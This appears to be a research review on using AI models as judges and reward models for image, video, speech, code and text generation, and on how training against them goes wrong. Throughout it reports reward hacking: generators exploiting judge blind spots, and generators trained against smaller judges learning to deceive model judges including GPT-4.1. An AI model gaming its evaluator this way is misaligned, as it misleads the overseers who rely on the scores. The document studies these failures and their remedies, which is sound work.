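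The encoders had usually registered the blur. On images where one of the models had ignored it, a classifier trained on each model's encoder could detect it with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' answers changed only 2% to 11% of the time. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, similarly estimate that 84% of one LLaVA model's errors and 70% of one Qwen model's errors occurred even though the model had encoded the necessary evidence. Giving a judge a different encoder would therefore address only part of the problem.

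### Generated images

One might expect an image generator and its judge to share fewer errors, because they are usually different kinds of network and because drawing something badly is different from misreading it. Many generators refine random noise into a picture, while a vision-language model turns a picture into text. *UniCorn* (2026) reports that unified models, which both read and generate images, can criticise the errors in a picture of a scene that they fail to generate correctly themselves, and it treats this gap as an opportunity for a model to teach itself.

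But the two networks often share parts or sources. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) reports that the generator Qwen-Image works from the final internal state of a language model, and that BAGEL combines reading and generation in one network. Other designs share less. According to *SelfThinker* (2026), Janus-Pro uses separate encoders for reading and generating.

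Captions may also cause a judge and a generator to share errors. If a captioning model often confuses left and right, a generator trained on its captions may put objects on the wrong side, and a judge trained on the same captions may accept the result. A benchmark's videos and captions can also share a source. Wei and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the reference captions for the videos in UniVBench, some of which came from Google's Veo 3, though three people checked each caption. A related problem arises in code review when the model judging a fix has memorized the official one from training.

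Direct tests on generated images are rare. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured errors that two judges share. For each of 398 prompts, the vision-language model InternVL3.5-8B picked the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged the picked image and one image from a version of the generator trained on an object detector's score, and people checked both images.

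Qwen accepted 95% of the correct images in each group. It also accepted 34.7% of the wrong images that InternVL had picked, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained generator. According to Bhatnagar, this is because InternVL had chosen each pick over 15 alternatives, so the wrong ones tend to have errors that vision-language models miss. Two other judges, one from another family and one four times as large, accepted the wrong picks in much the same way.

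The explanation is plausible, but the two groups come from different versions of the generator, and those versions' wrong images may differ for other reasons. Wrong images drawn at random from the untrained version would make a better comparison. InternVL's language model also comes from the Qwen family, so the picker and the main judge are not fully independent.

A judge based on an object detector, as the training reward was, erred in the opposite direction. It accepted 89.7% of correct images from the trained generator but only 78.9% of correct picked images. People rated the trained generator 5.5 percentage points ahead of the picked images. The detector-based judge rated it 10.8 points ahead, while Qwen rated it 0.5 points behind. Each judge favoured the method that had used a similar model, either to pick images or to train the generator.

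Unified models could show whether a generator and judge with the same weights share errors. In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, Zhang and Tang (2026) had such models describe an image, generate a new one from the description and answer questions about the result. Even strong models often struggled, but a failure on a self-generated image may come from a bad image or from weak understanding (*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, 2026). UniVBench's reconstruction task, in which a model captions a video and then recreates it from the caption, has the same ambiguity.

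Jin and colleagues' design would resolve it. Several unified models would generate images for the same prompts, and people would mark the wrong ones. Every model would then judge all the images, with their sources hidden. If the models accepted their own wrong images more often than the other judges did, after the same adjustments for leniency and difficulty, that would be direct evidence of shared error.

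## Training experiments that optimise against a judge

When a judge serves as a reward model, the generator produces several outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training software adjusts the generator to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. Several of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which takes each output's score, subtracts the average score of the outputs for the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. If seven pictures for a prompt score 7 and the eighth scores 9, training makes pictures like the eighth more likely, regardless of why the judge scored it higher.

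Rare defects barely lower a judge's agreement with people, but training can make them common. Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's pictures has garish colours that the judge overrates and people dislike. If each round of training doubles the odds of garish colours, about half of all pictures will have them after ten rounds.

Researchers can't detect this kind of reward hacking from a rising score alone. They need a second measure of what users want, one that the training did not optimise, and the experiments differ mainly in how good that measure is.

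Uneven scores among good outputs can also distort a generator's training. Reward models usually learn from pairs in which one output is better than the other. Lian and colleagues point out that this training pushes the scores of good outputs above those of bad ones but doesn't limit the gaps between good ones. If one acceptable video scores far above another because of an irrelevant feature, training will push the generator towards that feature.

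Their remedy adds pairs of acceptable videos. For a score gap of Δ, the training penalty on such a pair is −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Lian and colleagues do not treat two unacceptable videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other. The remedy evens out scores only for videos like those people have labelled, and training can produce videos unlike any of them.

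### Three image rewards and their distortions

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and compared the results. One reward, HPS, predicts which pictures people will prefer. Another uses Grounding DINO, an object detector, to check whether the requested objects appear. The third, called ORM, is a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.

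Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. The detector and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier results, but the colours remained unrealistic. Under every reward, the generator also produced structural artifacts such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

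To find out why no reward prevented these errors, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but people had found visible artifacts in only one. A reward got one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

| Reward | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
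| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward (added by the team) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Similar accuracies in this table can have different causes. HPS does little better than chance, and MANIQA and Aesthetic Score pick the flawed picture more often than chance would explain. The detector and ORM usually score both pictures the same, but when their scores differ, the detector is right 78% of the time and ORM 74%. They usually neither reward nor penalise a third arm, so training on them does little to discourage one.

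ArtifactReward scores a picture by the probability that a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The team improved the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 labelled pictures. If any of those pictures came from the 202 pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high.

People labelled the pairs, but GPT-4o scored the final improvement on one benchmark, and two judge models trained to rate images scored it on the other. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS, GPT-4o's realism score rose from 0.45 to 0.58 for the smaller version of Janus-Pro and from 0.47 to 0.66 for the larger one. GPT-4o's beauty score fell, which the researchers attribute to less exaggerated colours.

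GPT-4o may not be a reliable check on this. It scored the smaller generator's realism at 0.36 before training and 0.45 after training on HPS alone, even though the researchers describe the pictures produced after HPS training as unrealistic. For the larger generator, the score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 after training on HPS. The training may have improved the weak smaller generator on balance, or GPT-4o may miss some of the same defects as HPS. Human ratings of the trained generators' pictures would settle the question.

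### A video reward that rose as motion stopped

The judge in *CoRe* saves a lot of computing by scoring a video while it is still a noisy internal representation in the generator, before it becomes frames. It chose the preferred video in 76% of held-out pairs.

The researchers first trained a small video generator, Wan2.1-1.3B, against a fixed version of the judge. Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, but the share of test videos with noticeable motion fell from 68% to 28% (from 49 to 20 of 72). A measure of image quality dropped from 67.9 to 64.2. A measure of whether the subject looks the same from frame to frame rose slightly, as one would expect when videos move less. The composite reward for video editing described earlier caused a similar loss of motion.

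By step 500, the judge gave generated videos an average score of 0.75 and real ones 0.55. The generated videos had formed a separate cluster in the judge's feature space, and only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours came from the other group. The judge had no labelled examples in the generated cluster, so its high scores there were extrapolations.

That run included some ordinary training on real videos, which restrained the generator. Without that training, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, but the videos were blurred by step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

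The remedy is to keep retraining the judge. Before each update to the generator, the judge takes about ten training steps on the generator's latest outputs, along with good and poor real videos. It learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones. Without the poor real videos, the judge could learn only to tell real videos from generated ones.

Updating the judge was not enough by itself. When the generator still had to reach a fixed high score, motion first rose to 84–90% and then fell to 17–19%. The full method therefore also replaces the fixed target with the score of a real video for the same prompt, and a generated video gains nothing by exceeding it. A further term keeps the generated video's features close to those of the real one.

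With all of these changes, 87% of videos had motion, and the average of six quality measures rose from 81.4 to 84.1. The method clearly kept the videos moving, but the evidence that it improved overall quality is weak. The appendix lists two runs of the full method with motion at 82% and 85%, and their six measures average 81.0 and 81.4, no better than before training. The figures for the fixed judge also conflict, with motion at step 500 given as 54% in one place and 67% in another. All the measures come from VBench, an automatic benchmark, rather than from viewers.

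### Slowed speech and unfinished robot tasks

Developers of speech generators often use a speech recogniser as the judge, because speech it transcribes correctly was probably pronounced clearly. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, cite earlier findings that generators trained this way tend to speak more slowly, because the recogniser then makes fewer mistakes. The speech scores highly but sounds sluggish to a listener who wanted a natural reading.

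Gao and colleagues added a penalty based on length. If the median reading in a group lasts 4 seconds, a 5-second reading loses 0.25 points. Training without the penalty had reduced the recogniser's error rate on English from 6.07% to 5.40%, and adding the penalty reduced it slightly further, to 5.28%. They report that the penalty also prevented slowing, but give no speaking rates. The penalty compares readings only with others in the same group, so if all eight slow down by the same proportion, none of them loses points for it.

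Another of their rewards encouraged variety in pitch and sound. It raised the error rate on English to 5.58%, yet they report, without giving the scores, that this version did best in subjective evaluation. Ranking the versions by the recogniser's error rate therefore gave a different order from the listeners' ranking. With two of the four training methods, the generator improved for the first 1,000 steps and then deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500.

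Robot training has a better second measure, because a simulator can check whether the robot completed its task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model judging success from video. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often registered success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

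The researchers reduced such errors by rewriting the judge's instruction. A second model proposed new wordings, and the software kept those that worked better on a few recorded demonstrations. For a task that involves moving a can, the results on clips from the demonstrations were:

| | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished attempts accepted (false successes) | 26.1% | 0% |
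| Finished attempts rejected (false alarms) | 0% | 31.2% |

This trade-off suits training, though it looks like a poor one for someone checking single videos. A false success teaches the robot to repeat the wrong behaviour, while a false alarm mostly slows learning. The search for a new instruction therefore gave correct rejections 100 times as much weight as correct acceptances. With those weights, a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeated the search from different starting points to avoid selecting such a judge.

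Success rates in simulation rose by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, training with the rewritten instruction worked about as well as training with a hand-built success check. Some of the rewritten instructions were odd, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge identified it as red. An instruction fitted to a judge's visual errors could fail when the camera or lighting changes, a risk Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge.

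### A stronger judge kept out of training

Researchers who have no simulator can score the trained generator with a held-out judge, a stronger judge that gave no rewards during training. The most systematic test of this approach uses only text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9. They used those scores to train smaller judges, trained generators with rewards from the smaller judges, and then had the large model score the generators' answers.

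Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Generators trained against the immediate judges eventually got near-maximum scores from them, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell. With larger judges, the large model's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

A judge's agreement with the large model, measured beforehand, did not predict this outcome. Liu and colleagues measured it using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters and a list of criteria for each request reached 0.90, but training against it still led to reward hacking. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached only 0.86, yet generators trained against it earned steadily higher scores from the large model. Reasoning judges that had not learned from the large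 model's written reasoning did not have this advantage.

When Liu and colleagues read those high-scoring outputs, they found that the generators had learned to deceive model judges, including GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. So even a strong held-out judge can give higher scores when the outputs haven't improved, and people still need to read a sample of them. The large model was also not fully independent, because its scores were used to train the smaller judges. A held-out judge is most useful for detecting failure. If its scores fall while the reward rises, something has gone wrong, but if both rise, the generator may or may not have improved.

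### Predicting which loopholes training will find

Testing a judge in advance can reveal many flaws, but a generator may exploit only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to predict which one comes first. A bad kind of answer gains from training only if the generator produces it and the judge accepts it. Its exposure is therefore:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

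With 256 responses per training step, a flaw that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A flaw that appears in only 0.5% of responses but that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about once. Training will probably reinforce the first flaw more, although the second looks worse when the judge is tested alone.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of answer that contain no real solution but that some judges mark as correct. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12, compared with six for the flaw the judge accepted most often and two for the flaw the generator produced most often. In six further runs, they chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of the simpler measures gave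 opposite predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

Higher accuracy did not make the judge harder to exploit. The generator exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the model that judge came from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept more of the flawed answers the generator was producing.

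Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the way GRPO weights answers helps explain why. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a training weight of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). This weight is 2.47 when the judge accepts one answer and 0.54 when it accepts six. On a hard problem, the only accepted answer may be a worthless one, which training then reinforces strongly.

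These flaws were rare in the original generator, with 19 cases in 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. Without planted flaws, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only which flaw dominates first. Another flaw that the judge accepts more often can later replace it.

The method has not been tested on images or video here, but it may explain why the generator in *CoRe* so quickly stopped producing videos with motion. About a third of its videos had no noticeable motion before training, so if the judge overrated still videos, the generator was already producing many of them. A developer could make a similar rough estimate by counting common defects in a sample of the generator's outputs and measuring how often the judge accepts each one.

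### Training that people also rated as better

Wang and colleagues found no sign of reward hacking in their study of code for physics animations. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on correct examples, then used reinforcement learning, the score-and-update loop described above, for 150 steps. Three vision-language models voted on whether each video met all of its 4 to 12 checks. A fourth model, which had given no rewards, scored the results, and people also rated them.

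| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that produce a playable video | 30.0% | 81.5% |
| Attempts that pass, according to the fourth model | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Attempts that pass, according to people | 6.1% | 15.8% |
| Agreement between the fourth model and people | 88.2% | 88.7% |

The pass rate rose more when people judged the outputs than when the model did. Reward hacking would produce the opposite, so this is good evidence that the generator improved.

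The stable agreement is less informative because so few attempts pass that a judge that rejected every post-training attempt would agree with people 84.2% of the time. The 88.2% agreement also can't cover the same attempts as the pass rates. If the model judge passed 4.4% of attempts and people passed 6.1%, they could disagree on at most 10.5%, so they must agree on at least 89.5%. The agreement figures may cover only attempts that produced a video.

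The table also shows that people passed about 20% of playable videos before reinforcement learning and 19% after it, so almost all of the gain came from more of the code producing a playable video. Code that fails to run gets no reward, and exploiting a judge's visual errors can't change that. The experiment with the smaller model was therefore a weak test of whether training would exploit those errors.

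A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, provides a better test. On a matched set of attempts in which every version of the model produced a playable video, the share that the fourth model passed rose from 24% to 44%, so either the content of the videos improved or the judge became easier to satisfy. People agreed with the judge on 86.9% of the trained model's outputs, which suggests real improvement, but they did not rate the model's outputs from before reinforcement learning. Training was also short in both cases. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the generators that eventually deceived their judges improved only slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000.

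Running the code probably helped. Wang and colleagues also tried a judge that read the code without running it or watching the video. The rewards it gave rose at least as high during training, but the resulting generator performed worse. On outputs from another model, this judge agreed with people 69.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a judge that watched the video.

In *RewardDance* (2025), Wu, Gao and colleagues at ByteDance make a broader claim for larger judges. They trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model compares a new picture with a reference picture for the same prompt, and the reward is the model's estimated probability that the new one is better. Human evaluators then checked whether pictures from generators trained with these rewards showed the main elements of 240 prompts.

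| Size of reward model | Seedream 3.0 | FLUX.1-dev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.1 | 67.0 |
| 1 billion | 74.9 | 70.7 |
| 2 billion | 75.3 | 72.4 |
| 4 billion | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 billion | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| 26 billion | 84.8 | 73.6 |

These human ratings of trained generators, which the image study by Hong and colleagues lacks, show a clear benefit from larger reward models. People also rated text-to-video results, which followed the same trend. A reward model's accuracy on pairs like its training data poorly predicted the quality of the trained generator. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate on such pairs than the 2-billion one (65.4% against 69.4%), but training with it produced a much better version of Seedream. Accuracy on pairs from other sources matched generator quality more closely.

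Wu and colleagues also claim to have resolved reward hacking, but their evidence does not establish this. They infer it from the spread of rewards late in training. With small reward models, the spread nearly vanished, which they interpret as the generator repeating a few high-scoring kinds of picture. With the 26-billion-parameter model, it stayed wide. A wide spread suggests that the outputs remained varied, but varied outputs can still exploit a judge, and an inconsistent judge can also produce a wide spread. The human evaluators checked whether the requested elements were present, so their scores might not reveal flaws such as garish colours or a bent racket.

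The results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that larger immediate judges delayed reward hacking and raised the peak but did not prevent the fall, because ByteDance may have stopped training before any fall began. Testing this would require a longer training run, with people rating pictures from several points in it.

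## Experiments that change how the judge works

Developers can retrain a judge on examples of a known weakness, which is how the motion-aware reward learned to give slowed videos lower scores. Researchers have also tried giving the judge extra measurements or a better list of requirements, making it describe the images before it scores them, and showing it a debate between two models. Developers can also leave some verdicts to people. The table gives the results before and after each change.

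| Change | Task | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acoustic measurements as hints | Compare recordings on separate qualities (score out of 100) | 42.3 | 48.5 |
| The same hints | Choose the better recording overall | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Structured visual checks, without training | Choose the better edited image | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| People edit the rubric | Accept or reject software patches | 70% | 78% |
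| Two models debate | Answer questions about images | 55.0% | 60.5% |
| People review the closest third | Choose the better video | 73% | 86% |

The debate row counts correct answers to questions with a known answer, and the others measure agreement with people. The last row is a calculation, not an experiment. Because the tasks differ, the table can't be used to determine which remedy is best.

### Acoustic measurements as hints

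Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), who found that speech judges favour louder recordings and richer wording, also tried to build a better judge in *SpeechCritic*. In a task much like dubbing, the judge receives an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. It first compares the two versions on the speaker's voice, emotion, timing, pronunciation and technical faults, with ties allowed. It must then pick one as better overall.

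Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro found too many differences. It called a tie in 19.8% of its verdicts on individual qualities, compared with 55.1% of people's verdicts.

Twenty native Japanese speakers who also understand English supplied the human verdicts, usually three per comparison. The team used 315 comparisons to develop the hints and kept 290 for testing. For each of 14 automatic measurements, they checked how well the difference between the two recordings predicted the listeners' verdicts on comparisons left out of the fitting. They kept measures of voice similarity and emotional intensity, a combination of duration and loudness pattern for timing, and a speech recogniser's error rate for pronunciation. No measurement predicted verdicts on technical faults better than a baseline that used only how often listeners gave each answer, so the judge got no hint for that quality.

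They then converted each difference into probabilities for "A is better", "tie" and "B is better". Each probability is proportional to e^(α + βz), where *z* is the standardised difference and α and β are fitted separately for each answer. Suppose α is 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the other two, and β is 1 for A, 0 for a tie and −1 for B. When *z* is 0, the probabilities are 27% for A, 45% for a tie and 27% for B. When *z* is 1, they are 57%, 35% and 8%. Gemini received the recordings and the probabilities, which it could override.

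Huo and colleagues scored the separate qualities with macro-F1. This measure gives the judge a score for each of the three possible answers, combining how often the judge is right when it gives that answer with the share of human verdicts of that kind it matches. It then averages the three scores. A judge that never called a tie would score zero for ties, however well it picked winners.

The hints raised this score by 6.3 points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.4) and brought the rate of ties 10.4 points closer to people's. The accuracy of the overall choice changed by −1.5 points, with an interval from −7.0 to 4.0, so the true effect could be a modest gain or a sizeable loss.

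Better verdicts on the five qualities did not improve the judge's overall verdict, although the two are closely linked for human listeners. Adding up listeners' votes on the five qualities predicts their overall choice 93.0% of the time. But part of the judge's improvement came from calling more ties, which often leaves the overall winner unchanged. On pronunciation, for example, Gemini called ties in 21% of comparisons without hints and 47% with them, compared with 70% for listeners. If Gemini had wrongly preferred A's pronunciation but chose A overall for its timing, correcting the pronunciation verdict to a tie would not change its overall choice. The judge also received no hint about how to weigh the five qualities.

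So there is no evidence that the hints help someone choose between two dubs. They would be more useful to an engineer checking whether a voice system has a problem with timing or accent. Even for that purpose, the judge is well short of people. A single listener scores 78.8 against the majority of listeners, though this figure is slightly inflated because the majority includes that listener's own vote.

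The team used Gemini with hints to label more than 10,000 further comparisons and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the results. The model reached 69.5% on the overall choice and 52.4 on the separate qualities. Further training with rewards for correct verdicts raised the overall figure to 71.8% but lowered the score on the separate qualities to 47.6, probably because the model earned no reward for correctly calling a tie. All of the overall gain came from comparisons on which most listeners agreed, where accuracy rose from 81.8% to 85.7%. Where listeners were split, accuracy stayed at 52.2%, close to chance. On an outside benchmark of commercial English-to-Spanish dubbing, a judge trained by the same method scored 38.7 on the separate qualities, slightly below the 40.0 that Gemini scored without hints.

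### Checking claims against the image

Image judges often write a long comparison before they give their scores, and the image tends to influence the text less as the text gets longer. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) therefore has its judge describe the images first. The judge then lists the claims in each output, checks them against the descriptions, compares the outputs on set criteria and scores each from 1 to 10. If a user asks for a lamp to be removed from a photo of a desk, for example, the judge has to record whether each edited photo still contains a lamp before the photos' polish can affect its judgment.

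The team first tried these instructions on an untrained open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, using 500 pairs from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2. The model got 19 more pairs right on image editing and eight or nine more on visual reasoning. The visual reasoning gain could easily be chance. The image editing gain would be statistically significant only if the old and new instructions produced different verdicts on fewer than about 94 of the 500 pairs.

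Training also addressed position bias. The judge had been choosing the first output about two thirds of the time, although that output was better only half the time. At least about one verdict in six was therefore wrong, however well the judge perceived the images.

To correct this, the training software swaps the two outputs and their labels in the judge's notes, deletes the final comparison and scores, and has the judge write them again. The judge earns one point for preferring the same output after the swap, one point for agreeing with the correct label, and up to 0.2 points for using the right format. After training with this reward, the judge chose the two positions almost equally often.

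As the reward is described, a judge earns the consistency point even if it prefers the worse image in both orders. The judge also keeps its original notes after the swap, so it can be consistent even if those notes describe the images wrongly. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could earn the reward through "consistency theater", writing coherent notes that have little to do with the images.

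The judge's consistency did depend to some extent on the images. For the untrained model, it was highest with the real images, lower with a blank image and lowest with images from other pairs. Accuracy fell to near chance with either replacement. Because the test used the model before training, it doesn't show whether training made the judge rely more on the images.

The trained judge agreed with the benchmark's labels on 77.0% of pairs across all four parts. It did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro while using only 3 billion parameters at a time, but it is still well behind people. Most of the improvement appears to come from training, not from the instructions alone. A preference benchmark can't prove that the judge used the images because, as Khanbayov and Kurban point out, the visually correct answer in such curated pairs is usually also the more fluent one.

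### Rubrics that people edit

Many of the disputed verdicts on the Django patches depended on what a fix was supposed to do. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) tested whether writing down the requirements makes judgements more reliable. They used bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect problems such as a program reading a value before it has been set.

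Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and used them to judge 52 patches, all of which passed the test that had exposed the bug. Agreement among the three, measured by kappa, was only 0.31. Each then judged the patches again with a colleague's rubric, and the kappa between their own first and second verdicts was 0.35 to 0.49. Pairs of raters using the same rubric reached 0.53 to 0.84, so raters agreed more with a colleague who used the same rubric than with themselves when they switched rubrics. The three then worked out a common template and wrote better rubrics. Three new raters using these rubrics reached a kappa of 0.66.

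For the main study, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each bug from the report and the official fix. One developer edited the draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting unnecessary requirements, such as a rule that changes must be minimal. They also removed details that only the official fix would satisfy. Gemini then used the edited rubrics to judge 115 patches. Three people independently judged the same patches with the same rubrics, then discussed any disagreements. The error counts below were calculated from the published rates.

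| Patches | Wrong patches accepted | Right patches rejected | Kappa with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 81 on which people agreed at once | 8 of 46 | 2 of 35 | 0.75 |
| 34 on which people first disagreed | 14 of 25 | 1 of 9 | 0.22 |
| All 115 | 22 of 71 | 3 of 44 | 0.57 |

The kappa of 0.75 covers only the clear cases. The judge matched the final label on 19 of the 34 disputed patches, while rejecting all 34 would have matched 25. Some of these final labels may be debatable, but a developer with a new patch doesn't know in advance whether it will be clear or disputed.

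Kappa over all 115 patches was much lower, at 0.38, when the judge used Gemini's unedited rubrics. The published rates imply that editing cut the number of correct patches the judge rejected from 15 to 3, while the number of wrong patches it accepted went from about 19 to 22. The edits therefore helped the judge accept valid alternatives to the official fix, but didn't help it catch more faulty patches.

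This comparison also favours the edited rubrics, because the raters used them to produce the labels. High agreement shows that the judge and the raters applied the rubric in the same way, but both could miss a requirement that the rubric leaves out. The raters were experienced engineers, though they had not written the code they reviewed.

Because one rubric covers every patch for the same bug, editing it is most useful when many patches need judging. Shi and colleagues generated 20 patches per bug. Editing a rubric for a single patch could take as long as reviewing the patch. The team has not yet measured how much time the method saves.

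### Arguments in place of the image

A rubric helps only if the judge can tell whether an output meets it. Debate is meant to help when this is hard to judge. Two models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts that in one of their experiments, debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images.

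Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions. In some, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. On these, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than without it, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On questions about images, the judge also saw the image, and debate made no significant difference compared with answering directly (p = 0.11). The judge and debaters there were all Gemini 1.5 Pro, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up for.

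Kenton and colleagues also tested consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge questions it. When the model had chosen a wrong answer, the judge detected the error much more often in a debate than in a consultancy.

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, withheld the image from the judge. Two vision-language models answered a question about an image and debated only if their answers differed. Each model described the image and defended its own answer over two rounds. A text-only model then gave a verdict based on the descriptions and arguments. The table shows accuracy on the questions where each model disagreed with another.

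| Model | On its own | After consultancy | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

The large gains for the weaker models overstate what debate adds, because their opponents were often right and a developer could have used the stronger model from the start. The row for Qwen, the strongest debater, is a better guide. Qwen gained 5.5 points from debate and nearly as much from consultancy. When one debater was much more accurate than the other, both methods could make the results worse.

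The judge was also a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, while each debater had about 7 billion. Some of the gain, especially on mathematical questions, may therefore come from the judge working out the answer from the descriptions rather than weighing the arguments.

Debate made it harder to win with a wrong answer. Models won debates about as often as they were right, but in consultancy three of the four persuaded the judge more often than they were right. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that a debater can still mislead the judge by eloquently describing something that isn't in the image.

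Huo and colleagues found a hint of the same problem when people compared explanations from two of their speech judges. Listeners preferred the longer, more detailed ones in 15 of 25 cases and the shorter ones in five, mainly when at least one of the verdicts was wrong. However, listeners gave the same overall preference only 27% of the time when they saw a comparison again.

In the reading experiments, debaters quoted the article, and software checked that each quotation appeared in it. A judge that can't see an image has no similar way to check a claim that a door is open. Showing it a crop of the door would help, but the judge would then be relying on perception again.

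A judge can best rely on arguments instead of its own perception when the debaters agree on what is visible but disagree about what follows from it. In the cucumber video, one model might point out that a knife cutting in that direction could not have produced those slices, and a judge without the video could follow the reasoning. Debate can't help if neither model notices the direction of the cut, or if both make the same mistake.

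People may gain more from debate than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 people on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not improve when participants read only one side's argument (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance.

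These debates were about text. They make it reasonable to try showing human reviewers the case for each of two images or videos, but we do not yet know whether this would help people who can look at the outputs themselves. Using debate to train models also carries the risk that the debaters learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which this happened and another in which debate reduced reward hacking.

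### Sending close calls to people

A developer can also keep the judge as it is and have people review the cases where it is least certain. The VibeVideoBench results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The judges' averaged scores agreed with people on 73.3% of pairs, but on only 63% of the third or so with the smallest gap in score. If people decide those pairs and their verdicts count as correct, agreement becomes:

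73.3% + ⅓ × (100% − 63%) = 85.6%

Out of 1,000 pairs, people would review about 333, correcting about 123 verdicts and confirming the other 210. The videos requested in VibeVideoBench average 2.8 minutes, so playing the 333 pairs once, with both videos side by side, would take about 15 hours.

Reviewing a random third of the pairs would raise agreement to 82.2%. Choosing the pairs with the closest scores instead adds only about three points to that, so the gap in score is a weak guide to which verdicts are wrong.

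The 85.6% figure is also optimistic because close pairs are probably hard for people too. If a reviewer matched the reference verdict on 80% of these pairs, agreement would rise only to about 79%.

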